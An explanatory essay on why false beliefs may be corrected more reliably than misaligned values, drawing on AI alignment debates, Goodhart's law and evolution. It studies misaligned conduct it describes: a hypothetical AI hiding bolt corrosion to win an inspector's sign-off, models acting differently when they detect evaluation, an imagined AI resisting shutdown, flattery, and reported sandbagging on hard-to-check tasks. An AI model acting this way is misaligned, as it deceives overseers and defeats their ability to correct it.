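# Why physical reality corrects false beliefs more reliably than human sanctions correct bad values

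## What it means for reality or people to correct an agent

An agent is anything that acts on its beliefs to get what it wants. People are agents, and companies and some AI systems behave like them. An agent can have false beliefs or bad aims. Some writers on AI safety hold that a false belief makes an agent's plans fail whether or not anyone is watching, while a bad aim causes the agent trouble only if other people notice it and object. The asymmetry is the claim that reality therefore corrects false beliefs more reliably than people correct bad values. Its defenders sometimes shorten it to "reality hits back". If the claim is right, developers who want AI systems to be both competent and well-meaning may get competence without good intentions.

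Suppose a town uses an AI to design a footbridge and to write the safety report that the town's inspector reads before the bridge opens. The AI assumes that a crowd will never exceed two people per square metre, so it expects at most two hundred people on the hundred-square-metre deck. It adds a 50% margin and designs the bridge to carry three hundred. When a festival fills the deck with five hundred people, the bridge collapses, whether or not the inspector found the calculation convincing.

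In another version of the case, the load figure is right, but the AI's own calculations show that road salt will eat through the anchor bolts in about fifteen years. The AI wants the inspector's signature more than it wants a safe bridge, so it leaves the result out and writes a polished paragraph about corrosion in general. Its beliefs about the world are all correct, and the inspector signs, as it predicted. Anyone who would penalise the AI must first detect the deception. When the bolts fail, the wreckage may lead investigators to the omission, but the penalty will still come from the investigators and the courts.

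### Beliefs, values and sanctions

In this argument, a belief is a state that represents the world as being a certain way and that the agent relies on to predict and plan. A value is something the agent wants. Philosophers call a value final if the agent wants it for its own sake, and instrumental if the agent wants it as a means to something else. Applied to an AI, these words describe what its predictions rely on and what its actions steer towards, and leave open whether it has any inner life.

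The asymmetry is mainly a claim about final values, because instrumental values depend on beliefs, which reality can correct. Suppose the AI seeks the signature because it thinks inspectors catch dangerous designs. If it then learns that this inspector signs everything, it loses its reason for caring about the signature. An AI that wants the signature for its own sake could learn the same fact and have no reason to change course.

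An agent gets feedback from reality when a prediction or plan fails because the world is not as the agent believed. A sanction is any reward or penalty that people attach to conduct, from a frown or a bad rating to a fine, a lawsuit or a lost reputation. Neither is a correction by itself. If a structure collapses under a crowd, the collapse corrects the designer only if the designer estimates crowds differently afterwards, or if the town replaces the designer with one that does. Likewise, a reprimand corrects an agent only if the agent then changes or is replaced.

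Applying the claim to AI requires two more terms, "capabilities" and "alignment". Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, define capabilities as the tasks a system can perform and how competently it performs them, and alignment as its propensity to use those capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, use "alignment" for the work of making a system aligned, and note that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) describes a common and much broader usage, in which an aligned system is simply one that reliably does the tasks users give it, so reducing a model's factual errors counts as aligning it.

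Under that last usage, the wrong crowd estimate would also be a failure of alignment, and there would be no asymmetry. The claim depends on a narrower sense of alignment, the match between what a system pursues and what its makers or users intend. Capability then covers how accurately the system models the world and how well it plans. By these definitions, the AI that hid the corroding bolts was capable and misaligned.

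### How developers train a language model

Most of the argument concerns language models, which are neural networks that store what they have learned in a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. In the first stage of training, called pre-training, the model repeatedly predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text. A loss function measures how far each prediction is from the actual continuation, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce that loss. According to Bengio and colleagues, this stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

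Nobody approves or disapproves of individual guesses during pre-training. People influence the process earlier, since they wrote most of the text and developers decide what to keep. Those decisions can affect a model's aims as well as its knowledge. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, for example, lists alignment improvements that start with the composition of the pre-training data. The loss function compares a guess with the text rather than with the world. If a thousand pages repeat the same wrong table of crowd loads, a model lowers its loss by repeating it too.

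A pre-trained model can continue a document but does not reliably follow instructions, so developers next fine-tune it on prompts paired with good responses. The loss function is the same, but the text to match is now an answer that somebody chose as an example. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark paper describing how the open OLMo 2 models were made, counts 939,344 prompts in the released collection. People's contribution can be indirect, since other models now draft much of this material. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026) reports that developers of the later Olmo 3 models used about 4.9 million chip-hours to generate synthetic data for fine-tuning and the stages after it.

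Human opinion enters training most directly through reinforcement learning from human feedback. Raters compare the model's answers, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which answers the raters prefer. The reward model then scores new answers, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The score is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for what the developers want. It predicts the raters' opinions, which are themselves a proxy for the quality of the answers. A shorter method, direct preference optimisation, skips the reward model and trains on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but the feedback still records what a person, or a model acting as judge, preferred.

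When a computer can check an answer, developers can score it without relying on anyone's opinion. A verifiable reward comes from an automatic check, such as a test suite for code or a proof checker for mathematics. *OLMo-Detect* describes the method as replacing the learned reward model with a fixed, rule-based verifier. The language model produces many attempts, the verifier checks them, and training shifts the weights towards the attempts that passed. People still choose the problems and write the checks, but they don't judge the answers. Preference data can still influence training, as in the two OLMo 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights, where the component that estimates how much reward to expect was initialized from a reward model. The contents of *Olmo 3* (2025) list the stages in the order given here, with reinforcement learning last.

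The footbridge AI might practise load calculations against a structural simulator that marks each design as standing or fallen, and practise report-writing against a reward model built from engineers' ratings. Its training would then include the asymmetry between correction by reality and correction by people, although the simulator contains only the crowds that someone specified.

What the AI does on a real bridge depends on generalisation, which is how far what it learned in training carries over to new kinds of situations. Bengio and colleagues distinguish two ways this can go wrong. In goal misspecification, the reward is a poor proxy for the intended goal from the start, as it would be if the engineers had rated reports for polish. In goal misgeneralisation, the system learns a wrong goal that fits all its training data. Suppose no practice bridge ever had a flaw worth hiding. An AI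 whose goal is to keep inspectors well informed and an AI whose goal is to get signatures would write the same reports and earn the same scores. Their behaviour would differ only when they came to the corroding bolts.

### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, the standard name for trouble with proxies, comes from British monetary policy. In 1970 the economist Charles Goodhart, then at the Bank of England, estimated how much money people hold at given incomes and interest rates, and found the relationship quite stable. The Bank used his result as one argument for lifting its direct controls on lending in 1971. Goodhart (1997), in *Whither Now?*, reports that the broad measure of money, which the Bank preferred, then grew far faster over 1972 and 1973 than his equation predicted. He attributes much of this growth to the new regime, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits. They bid interest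 rates up so far that some borrowers could arguably make a profit by depositing the money they had borrowed. Such lending raises the money figures without financing any purchases.

The equation for a narrower measure of money, which the Bank had not chosen, held up. Goodhart also saw that in most developed countries, the relationship that broke down most emphatically was almost always the one for the measure the central bank had picked as its indicator. He made the observation in what he calls a "jocular footnote" for a 1975 conference at the Reserve Bank of Australia. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, give the original wording, which is that a pattern found in past statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

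The better-known version of Goodhart's law is by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure" (quoted in FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry on open scholarship). Strathern (1997), in *'Improving ratings'*, was writing about the audit of British universities, where procedures meant to monitor teaching and research had, in her view, begun to endanger them. Her version is broader than Goodhart's remark, which concerned statistical relationships that governments try to exploit, and Manheim and Garrabrant complain that wide use has left the term ambiguous. In AI research, the term usually means that a proxy tends to stop tracking its target once someone optimises the proxy strongly, which can happen by several mechanisms.

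An inspector's signature is a proxy for a safe bridge. When designers aim only to build well, the bridges that get signed off tend to be safe. A capable AI that aims at the signature instead can get one for an unsafe bridge. Goodhart's law applies to automatic tests as well as human judgment, because a test is also a proxy. Even a year of carrying ordinary traffic is only a proxy for whether a bridge can hold a festival crowd.

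### Four questions about a source of correction

The asymmetry compares two sources of correction as if each were simply strong or weak. In fact a source can do well on one of these questions and badly on another:

1. Is there a signal at all?
2. Does the signal depend on what someone notices?
3. Can the agent satisfy it without making the intended change?
4. Does the correction persist when its source goes away?

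Both reality and people can fail to send a corrective signal. If no festival ever comes to town, the bridge may never have to carry more than two hundred people, and the wrong estimate does no harm. If the AI had guessed ten people per square metre, the bridge would have stood and the town would only have overpaid for steel. Something similar happens in training with verifiable rewards. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* explains that Olmo 3's developers discarded practice problems that the model already solved too often, because they gave it nothing useful to learn from. Similarly, people don't sanction the author of a safety report that nobody reads.

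The defenders' case depends most on noticing. Five hundred people weigh the same whatever anyone believes, but the inspector's response depends on an understanding of the bridge that comes from a report the AI wrote. An inspector who takes out a bolt and tests the steel, though, has much less need to trust the report.

An agent may also stop the correction without changing as intended. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system earns a high reward in a way its designers did not intend. After a scolding for a misleading report, the AI might start reporting honestly, or it might learn which omissions this inspector tends to catch. It could also avoid correction by reality. If it kept its false estimate of two hundred people but built the bridge to carry six hundred, the bridge would hold and the AI would never discover its mistake. Deceiving the inspector is worse for the town, because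 the bolts keep rusting while the inspector believes the bridge is sound.

Correction by reality also persists in a way that correction by people may not. A designer who goes back to the old crowd estimate will meet the same crowds at the next festival, but inspectors retire and inspection budgets shrink. A sanction outlasts the people who apply it only if the agent internalises the rule, holding it as its own and following it when unobserved. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) raised the worry, as a possibility in principle, that a system able to reason about whether anyone is observing it could learn from human feedback to behave as desired only while oversight is in place. A year later, Casper and colleagues reported that some frontier systems had recognised when they were being evaluated and had changed their behaviour in response. In one case, the testing group Apollo Research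 found that Claude 4.6 remarked on being tested so often that the group's evaluations could not provide reliable evidence of the model's alignment. That is evidence of behaviour tied to signs of a test, but it does not settle what the model would pursue when it saw no such signs.

### During training and after deployment

During training, a wrong answer raises the loss or earns a low reward, and the model's weights change in response. After deployment the weights ordinarily stay fixed, though the model can still respond to what it encounters. If a simulation fails halfway through a design, the AI can read the error message and revise its plan, but the lesson is lost when the task ends unless something records it. Casper and colleagues divide safety research the same way, into methods for specifying, building and verifying a system before release and methods for monitoring and intervening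 afterwards.

People therefore have to make any lasting correction to a deployed model, even when the fault is a false belief. Bengio and colleagues describe developers gathering user feedback, monitoring performance and fine-tuning again to fix problems that appear in use. Anthropic states that the training data for Claude Sonnet 5.5 may include user data from feedback or bug reports. The footbridge collapses whether or not anyone sees it, but for the AI to learn from the collapse, someone has to trace it to the crowd estimate and put that finding where the model will use it. Until then, the unchanged model will give the same estimate to any other town that asks.

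## The view that reality corrects beliefs and nothing comparable corrects values

The best-known wording of this asymmetry comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022). Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities at least as broad as a person's) would kill everyone if developers built it with anything like current methods. In point 21 he writes, "When you have a wrong belief, reality hits back at your wrong predictions." He says reality does not hit back at a system whose goals fit the training signal on the cases its developers tried but not on a wider range of cases.

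Other writers have since filled in steps that Yudkowsky left brief. Put together, their argument runs as follows:

1. An agent with false beliefs tends to fail at whatever it is trying to do, so almost any task pushes it towards accurate beliefs and sound planning.
2. An agent can predict and plan well whatever it wants. Becoming more capable does not by itself move its final values towards the ones its makers intended.
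3. Only people, or measures that people design, can supply a signal in favour of the intended values. That signal contains predictable errors, and an agent can score well by exploiting them.
4. Even an accurate signal may produce an agent that wants something other than what the signal measures.
5. A capable agent finds and fixes its own false beliefs because they get in its way. It has no similar reason to fix values that its makers would call wrong.

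Therefore, when a capable AI meets situations unlike its training, its capability will tend to carry over better than its alignment.

Yudkowsky thinks alignment is possible in principle. He says that with a textbook from a hundred years in the future, researchers could probably build an aligned superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any person) in six months. He worries about the methods available now, and about a first serious failure that leaves nobody alive to try again.

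### One world, many possible goals

According to Yudkowsky, a question like "what is the environment really like?" has something close to a single answer. A model that gets it wrong predicts badly, and training corrects the error. The correction fits easily with the rest of what the model has learned, because it all describes the same world. This process also improves how the model forms beliefs.

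Goals differ from beliefs because many incompatible goals work equally well. An AI working on a footbridge needs the right crowd figure whether it wants a safe bridge or only the inspector's signature. If it wants only the signature, it can examine that goal carefully, find no contradiction and keep pursuing it. The philosopher W. V. Quine had earlier drawn a similar contrast between ethics and science, which observation can check.

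*A central AI alignment problem* (2022), by Yudkowsky's MIRI colleague Nate Soares, compares capability to an "attractor well", a hollow that a ball rolls into from many starting points. Soares argues that very different training tasks teach an AI the same lessons about thinking accurately and usefully, because a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, much as arithmetic underlies the sharing of apples. But being capable doesn't determine what the AI is optimising for, which Soares calls a "free parameter". He sees no equally strong well that would draw an AI's objectives towards the ones its developers prefer.

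Soares illustrates the difference with an imaginary team called OpenMind, which trains an AI in many games and simulations. The team trains the AI to stop convincing itself that bad situations are unlikely, and to let designated characters remove it from a game. The AI seems to learn both lessons. Then it becomes able to work well far outside its training, which he calls the "sharp left turn". It still avoids wishful thinking, because misjudging its situation would make it worse at anything it attempts. But it no longer accepts removal, because it couldn't achieve most of the things it might want if someone switched it off.

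Soares claims more here than the asymmetry requires. The asymmetry would hold if nothing pulled an AI's goals towards the intended ones. He also expects growing capability to push against some of those goals, and to do so fairly abruptly. The asymmetry could still hold even if he is wrong about both the push and its abruptness.

### People as the source of the signal

A model's prediction can be checked against the training data. Yudkowsky argues in point 18 of "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" that there is no comparable check on whether an output is aligned. A high reward may mean that the AI did what the person giving the reward wanted, or that it deceived, corrupted or replaced that person. In his view, better sensors don't remove the problem, because nobody knows how to specify a camera image that could appear only if the people outside the frame were safe.

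In point 20 he adds that human raters make regular, predictable errors. Developers can average out random errors but not consistent ones. Suppose the engineers who rate safety reports overrate polished ones by two points out of ten. Across a thousand ratings, the random differences between engineers largely cancel, but the two-point error remains. The more accurately a reward model predicts these ratings, the more closely it reproduces that error, and a model that predicts them perfectly will give a polished report worth six points a higher score than a plain one worth seven.

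Yudkowsky believes a powerful enough AI maximising human ratings would end up killing the raters. A reader can doubt that and still accept the premise, which requires only that the ratings contain errors and that a capable system can exploit them.

### Errors of skill and errors of desire

Lucius Bushnaq's *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well*, a post of 19 August 2026 written at the company Goodfire AI, offers an explanation for why unreliable training signals still produce capable models. Developers never fully know what their training environment contains, including mislabelled examples, bugs and strategies that nobody considered. But general ability lowers almost any loss, so a flawed environment still teaches it. If developers meant to train a model on weather records and loaded Spanish Wikipedia by mistake, the model would be poor at predicting weather but would still be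 more capable than when it started. Even cheating an automatic check takes skill if the check is good. Bushnaq gives proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, as an example of a task that probably demands real skill.

Good values don't lower the loss in the general way that true beliefs do. Bushnaq imagines a model with humanlike empathy that, while solving calculus problems, spends a little effort wondering whether calculus is the best use of its time. A model with stranger aims, better suited to ten million calculus problems in a row, would score slightly higher, and training would favour it. Raters may likewise reward agreeableness over sincerity. A model that held the intended values would pass up some chances to score, so it would tend to lose out to models that took them. Developers might not even recognise that the model with the intended values was better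 behaved.

These are thought experiments, and Bushnaq does not measure how large such penalties are. If the empathetic model scores only slightly lower, training might barely favour the alternative, and other influences on what the model learns could matter more.

His other argument concerns flaws that remain after training. In his example, a model has developed a habit of starting the answer to nearly every logarithm problem with a 2. Suppose it needs the base-10 logarithm of 5,000, which is about 3.699, and writes 2.699. Ten to the power of 2.699 is only 500, so any calculation that relies on the answer is out by a factor of ten. The model's code may then simulate a suspension bridge in a storm poorly. If the model's goal is a working simulation, it has a reason to find the mistake, ignore its habit and recalculate.

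Bushnaq compares this with a model that developers have trained to value niceness, using data in which flattering the rater sometimes scores better than being nice. The model comes to value doing things that seem nice, and also to want people to depend on it psychologically. It may notice its desire for dependence just as clearly as the other model noticed the wrong digit, but that desire doesn't make any simulation fail. If the model decides to change itself, it will do so based on the desires it already has. It might drop the flattery, but it might equally drop the niceness or merge the two into a new trait.

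The obvious reply is that a model could want to have the values its trainers intended, and would then treat the wish for dependence as a mistake. Bushnaq accepts this, but points out that developers would first have to instil the desire for the intended values, cleanly enough that it outweighs the model's other desires. Models are also limited in how far they can correct their own beliefs, because the flaw must be small enough that the model can still reason well, and it must interfere with something the model wants. A model that cared only about handing in an answer would have no reason to recheck the logarithm unless someone marked the answer.

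### Noticing what has gone wrong

One proposal is for developers to start with approval ratings, find where the ratings misdirect the model, and improve them. In a 2022 discussion of whether capabilities generalise further than alignment, the alignment researcher John Wentworth asked how developers would notice that a signal had failed. He argued that whatever they use to notice failures is the feedback that steers the project, because it governs every other adjustment they make. In his view, this feedback is also a poor proxy, since people often cannot tell when or where a problem occurred, even in hindsight.

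Suppose the town discovers that its engineers rate polished reports too highly, and hires an auditor to reread them. The developers retrain the AI until the auditor stops finding faults. If the auditor never asks about bolts, the AI can keep leaving out the corrosion while every figure the town looks at improves. Retraining on feedback works much better for capability. Wentworth noted that almost any feedback on a hard task favours a more able system, so developers can make a model more capable even with a crude measure of what they want.

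Wentworth concluded that aligning a strong optimiser must rely on something other than feedback, though he did not present this as a proof that alignment is impossible. Another researcher objected that an AI need not adopt its reward as its goal. A penalty for lying changes the process that produced the lie, and may leave an honest model even if a perfect liar could have received more reward. Wentworth answered that he meant whatever people finally look at when they judge how well the AI is doing, which need not be the reward. The objection is a good argument against the idea that training must produce an AI that seeks high ratings, but it leaves open how anyone could tell whether the penalty had produced honesty or more careful lying.

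Another proposal is to train AI assistants that help people spot deception. Wentworth replied that people would have to judge the assistants too, with the same fallible judgment. The proposal would also work only if exposing a deception were nearly always easier than carrying it out, because a hostile system would seek out the exceptions.

### Evolution and contraception

Yudkowsky and Soares cite human evolution as evidence that a process can produce general abilities without producing the goal it selects for. Natural selection favours genes that raise inclusive genetic fitness, which measures how well an individual's genes spread through its own offspring and those of its relatives. Human abilities have carried over to tasks that no ancestor faced, such as landing on the Moon, but humans have not come to desire fitness itself. Early humans ate because they were hungry and had sex because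 it felt good, and they could not have reasoned about genes. Their descendants can, but they have used their understanding of biology to invent condoms, which allow sex without reproduction.

Bushnaq draws the contrast within a single person. A surge of adrenaline helps someone escape a tiger but can spoil a maths test, so people who want to do well on a test try to correct this outdated reaction and stay calm. They don't feel a similar need to correct a desire for sex that no longer leads to children.

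This evidence does not fully fit the asymmetry. Natural selection does not depend on what anyone notices, and flattery does not affect it. The physical world gave feedback on human desires, in that people whose desires left them without surviving relatives passed on no genes, yet humans did not end up wanting fitness for its own sake. The case therefore provides little evidence about human raters. It supports Yudkowsky's separate premise, in point 16, that an accurate signal can leave an agent with a goal other than the one it rewards, a problem called goal misgeneralisation.

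Some writers, including Cannell in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), deny that humans have departed from what evolution selected for. The human population of about eight billion, far larger than that of any other ape, gives this view some support. Grace argues in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024) that humans are "weirdly aligned with natural selection" if natural selection is understood broadly. Critics replied that this substitutes the survival of a group for the spread of an individual's genes. Another reply is that the point may be true but of doubtful relevance. If continued existence is what counts, the analogy suggests that AI systems will become good at surviving, which would not reassure developers who wanted them to do something in particular.

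Soares's *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022) tries to settle the narrower question with thought experiments. Suppose someone offered to remove your enjoyment of beautiful scenery and replace it with calculations that served your genes better. Most people would refuse, and Soares concludes that they value the enjoyment itself. He also asks whether parents would stop loving their children if the children gave up their genomes and moved to silicon.

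A rebuttal, *Deprecated: Some humans are fitness maximizers*, treats a maximiser as an agent making its best attempt at a target, so a person could rely on proxies, do a mediocre job and still be a maximiser. One reply was that a man who really maximised fitness would donate sperm as often as possible, under a dozen false identities if necessary. The rebuttal's author later marked it as deprecated and admitted to being "entirely confused about what an optimizer/maximizer is". The disagreement is at least partly about what "maximiser" means.

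As a comment on Soares's post explains, the evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued in the late 1980s that animals do not represent fitness as a goal and try to maximise it. They have many specific adaptations that respond to things that correlated with fitness in the past, such as food, mates and kin. On this account, humans never abandoned the goal of fitness, because they never had it. They had proxies that worked in one environment and work less well in another. Soares and Yudkowsky fear something close to this for AI, so the correction changes their description of human evolution more than their argument.

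Soares says that humans trade fitness off against other things, which he hopes is uncontroversial. He separates this from the much stronger claim that if an AI cared about goodness only in the way humans care about fitness, the future would not be particularly good. One objection is that people love their children and many want to have them, so an AI that kept a comparable share of human values might be tolerable company. Soares answers that small mismatches grow as an agent gains options, because the best outcome by one standard is often extreme and may score badly by another. Human history does not directly test that claim.

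In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope argues against comparing human evolution with AI training. In most species, the animals in each generation collectively take many billions of learning steps, but what they learned is lost when they die. Natural selection then shifts the balance of inherited traits slightly. Humans suddenly pulled ahead once they could pass on large amounts of what they had learned. Language models already absorb human knowledge in large amounts, so Pope sees no reason to expect them to repeat that jump. Byrnes disputes this conclusion in *"Sharp Left Turn" discourse* (2025).

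Pope's objection is mainly about how suddenly capabilities will grow. An AI could improve gradually and still keep the wrong goals. Soares concedes a further weakness in the comparison with human evolution, which is that developers, unlike natural selection, can foresee a mismatch and change the training. Human evolution did produce great capability along with goals unlike the criterion it selected for, but this one case doesn't show how often that will happen when someone is trying to prevent it.

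### What would have to be true

This view compares how reliably beliefs and values are corrected, so it allows exceptions on both sides. It does require that false beliefs cause failures fairly often, and that the process that updates the agent registers those failures. The case is weaker if agents can do well for long periods while holding false beliefs that their plans never test. It is also weaker if the automatic checks used in place of reality during training are as easy to cheat as a human rater.

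This view holds only if learning more about the world does not lead an agent to better values. If moral claims are true or false in the way that claims about steel are, a capable enough agent might discover the true ones, but it would also have to care about them. If discovering them reliably made an agent care, values would not be the free parameter Soares describes.

The signals people give must contain errors that capable systems find and exploit. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), adapted from an internal Anthropic document, held that this difficulty had not really arrived, because reviewers could still understand what models were doing by reading their work and wanted help only with the volume. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), however, reported that models barely seemed to try on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to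 check, and that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved worse in practice than Anthropic's accounts suggested. These are one researcher's impressions of models that Anthropic has since replaced, but they match the argument's prediction that conduct will be worst where checking is hardest.

The argument also requires that values be harder to instil than knowledge. If experiments showed that trained values survive unfamiliar situations as well as trained skills do, they would count directly against the conclusion. Soares said in advance that it would not move him much if a language model answered moral questions as well as other questions. He observed that a chimpanzee follows human cues better than a squirrel does, but that this gives no reason to think a cleverer chimpanzee would give up its hunger. He said he might change his mind if researchers came to understand intelligence better, or if AI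 passed certain thresholds of capability without a sharp left turn, though he could not specify the thresholds. He also admitted that people who doubt his view may go on doubting it until it is too late, which he called inconvenient.

Finally, the view assumes that sanctions don't correct values the way failed predictions correct beliefs. If approval and punishment can lead an agent to internalise a rule, people can correct its values. And if courts and insurers can make harm expensive whatever the agent's motives, a town may get sound bridges even from an AI that cares only about signatures.

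## The view that training corrects values as firmly as beliefs

A model in training never touches a bridge. The training algorithm works from a loss or reward and follows its gradient, which is the direction to move each weight to improve that number. Suppose the footbridge AI's developers add two losses together:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × conduct loss

The prediction loss rises when the AI mispredicts the crowd, and the conduct loss rises when it leaves a known flaw out of a report. The total loss is the prediction loss plus λ times the conduct loss, and the developers choose λ. If they set λ to 3, an omission that adds 0.1 to the conduct loss adds 0.3 to the total, which is more than a misprediction that adds 0.2 to the prediction loss. The algorithm follows the gradient of the total, regardless of which part came from physics and which from somebody's preferences.

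Some researchers conclude that training corrects false beliefs more reliably than bad values only because of what developers happen to put in the loss. On this view, if developers penalise bad choices as often and as heavily as false predictions, training should correct both.

### Whether reality bites back from any loss

This disagreement is clear in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, a 2023 post by Matthew Barnett. Barnett argued that GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, and that people at MIRI had expected this to be harder. He did not claim that GPT-4 cared about good outcomes. Rob Bensinger of MIRI explained why he thought caring would be much harder to produce than understanding.

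Bensinger wrote that reality "bites back" when an AI has false beliefs, but not when it has the wrong preferences. A reasoning flaw that makes an AI worse at astrophysics will probably make it worse at economics too, but an AI can care less about human welfare without being any worse at astrophysics. Developers who want an AI to understand the world economy can teach it to reason, give it some basic facts and let it work out the rest. Bensinger saw no similar shortcut for making an AI want the economy to be in some particular state.

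A commenter called 1a3orn replied that training corrects whatever errors the developers' chosen loss penalizes. If examples of doing the right thing make up half the training data and half the test data, the loss penalizes wrong preferences as much as false beliefs, and the model should learn to act as its developers like. 1a3orn expected the reply that this would work only for fairly simple systems. An AI that solves complex problems has to go beyond its training examples, and its preferences might turn out to be wrong in those new situations.

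Bensinger answered with the example of an imaginary AI meant to play Atari games well and fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. He accepted that training can push an AI towards the diamond goal to some extent. But an AI might want only to calculate digits of pi, and believe that making diamonds will help because its programmers want diamonds. It would make the same diamonds and earn the same reward as an AI that wanted diamonds, so training would not select against it.

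1a3orn's next comment did not address this case, but there are two possible replies. First, training may discourage the detour through pi. Bushnaq argued that training penalises a model for spending effort on thoughts that don't help with the task, and an AI that must keep working out why diamonds serve pi is spending such effort. Second, false beliefs can also go uncorrected in training. If no practice crowd ever exceeds two hundred people, training won't penalise the footbridge AI's wrong estimate. After training, however, a crowd of five hundred makes the footbridge AI's own plan fail, whereas the pi-calculating AI makes no mistake by its own standards if it stops making diamonds once it no longer needs its programmers' goodwill.

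Bensinger added that learning one skill tends to help an AI learn others. Practice at one Atari game helps with other games, but it doesn't make an AI care more about diamonds. This difference matters less if developers can supply enough examples of good conduct, as 1a3orn proposed. It still suggests that good values would take more deliberate training than skills, because fewer of them would develop as a by-product of other training.

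His last point was that an AI with half the important abilities will tend to pursue the rest, while having half of human values creates no pressure to acquire the other half. 1a3orn disagreed, because feedback becomes more detailed as mistakes become smaller. An AI that has learned not to lie will lose reward until it learns that it may lie to Nazis. Similarly, an AI trained to walk by reinforcement learning stumbles before it walks cleanly. 1a3orn thought that only the training method creates a pull towards abilities or values, and pointed out that developers control all the gradients.

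They were partly describing different sources of pressure. Suppose the footbridge AI has learned to disclose every flaw, and now mentions the corroding bolts on page 900 of its report. Raters who read that far can mark the report down, and further training can teach the AI to put serious flaws first. If the AI had learned only half of structural mechanics, it would have its own reason to learn the rest, because its bridges would keep collapsing. 1a3orn's answer works as long as developers keep training the AI and can see what is missing.

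### Judging outcomes and bringing them about

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in 2024 that alignment probably generalises further than capability. He started from a conjecture, made in a paper on human feedback, that a reward model usually generalises better than the model it trains. If so, an AI might still judge reliably which outcomes are good in situations where it can no longer bring them about. He gave five reasons for his view.

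One argument for this view is that reward models seem easy to make. Developers often add only a small scoring layer to a language model, and language models already judge ethical questions about as well as people do because they have read so many human judgments. The layer's small size is weaker evidence of this ease than it seems, because the layer relies on everything the language model has learned. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025), for example, each reward model starts from the same network as the model it will train, with one layer added.

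Millidge also argues that caution works better for values than for abilities. An AI that doesn't know whether an outcome is good can assume it is bad and usually lose little, but one that doesn't know how to get something done has to explore and take the right risks. Caution protects people only when the AI recognises its own uncertainty. If raters have taught it that polished reports are good, it may confidently approve one that hides the corrosion.

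He thinks people mostly go wrong because they don't know what they want or can't get it, and very rarely because they mistake a bad situation for a good one. He also argues that young children know what they want long before they can get it. But in both cases people are judging by their own desires, and the AI that hid the bolts also knew that it wanted the inspector's signature.

An AI could judge perfectly by human standards and still not act on its judgment. The footbridge AI had to predict that the inspector would object to the corrosion in order to hide it. Barnett notes that an AI that understands human values might lie about them or stay silent. He argues only that a model that answers questions about them openly gives developers a usable measure of good outcomes. That would help with unreliable ratings, but developers would still have to get an AI to care about the outcomes that score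 well on the measure. Millidge admits that he doesn't completely understand how to do this for an AI that acts partly from trained habit. He also accepts that an AI optimising directly against a reward model could find inputs that fool the reward model.

### Whether checking is easier to learn

Millidge's remaining reason is that checking an answer is generally easier than producing one, as with mathematical proofs. Researchers use the term generation-verification gap when a model is better at recognising right answers than at giving them. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) defines the gap by comparing a model's accuracy on single attempts with its accuracy when a verifier picks one of several attempts. On three test datasets, picking the most common answer was more accurate than the average attempt. Suppose a model gets a load calculation right in 14 of 32 attempts, and its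 18 wrong answers are all different. A single attempt succeeds 44% of the time, but the most common answer is the right one. Counting answers takes no judgment of their quality, though, so this result alone is weak evidence of how well models judge.

Checking can also take less computation than solving. *Variation in Verification* (2025) tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 181 mathematics problems, both as a solver and as a checker of a much smaller model's attempts. GPT-4o did equally well in both roles, but it wrote an average of 483 tokens (word fragments) per problem as a solver and 193 as a checker.

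In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) tested whether models also learn to confirm a fact before they can state it. They invented 150 facts, such as the cure for a nonexistent disease, and trained eight open models on paraphrases of them. The models consistently learned to confirm the facts first. When training moved on to unrelated facts, their ability to state the original ones collapsed, while their ability to confirm them declined more slowly and settled at a higher level.

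Those results favour Millidge's view, but another fits it less well. When Davidson and colleagues trained the models on a new answer to an old question, the models stopped giving the old answer but still accepted it as correct, along with the new one. No training example had marked the old answer as wrong. If moral judgments behave the same way, developers might train an AI to write candid reports and find that it still approves of evasive ones.

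The evidence on human preferences is more mixed. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* examines why developers get better results by training through a reward model than by training directly on the same preferences. A reward model adds no information, and the paper proves that the two methods give the same result under idealised assumptions, but in practice their results differed. On a summarising task, GPT-4o preferred a directly trained model's summaries to human ones 49.7% of the time, compared with 56.1% for a model trained from the same starting point through a reward model. The explanation that held up best in the paper's tests was that the rule for judging summaries is simpler than the rule for writing them, and so easier to learn in training.

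*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) gives reason to doubt that this gap explains which judges generalise well. It compares an explicit reward model, which has an added scoring layer, with an implicit one, which scores an answer by how much more likely training has made it. The two are nearly identical, but the implicit kind generalises worse. The paper proves that the implicit kind can learn to judge answers without learning to produce good ones. In one experiment, both kinds learned to recognise round trips that visit every point in a network exactly once, and each was right on at least 98% of test examples.

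So verifiers often seem easier to learn, as Millidge says, but most of this evidence comes from questions with known answers. Davidson and colleagues distinguish these from matters of taste, where people can recognise quality they can't produce, but nobody can measure it objectively. Judging whether a plan is good for people is often closer to a matter of taste. Millidge's claim is also about unfamiliar situations, where neither reward models nor the models they train seem to generalise very well, according to *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*.

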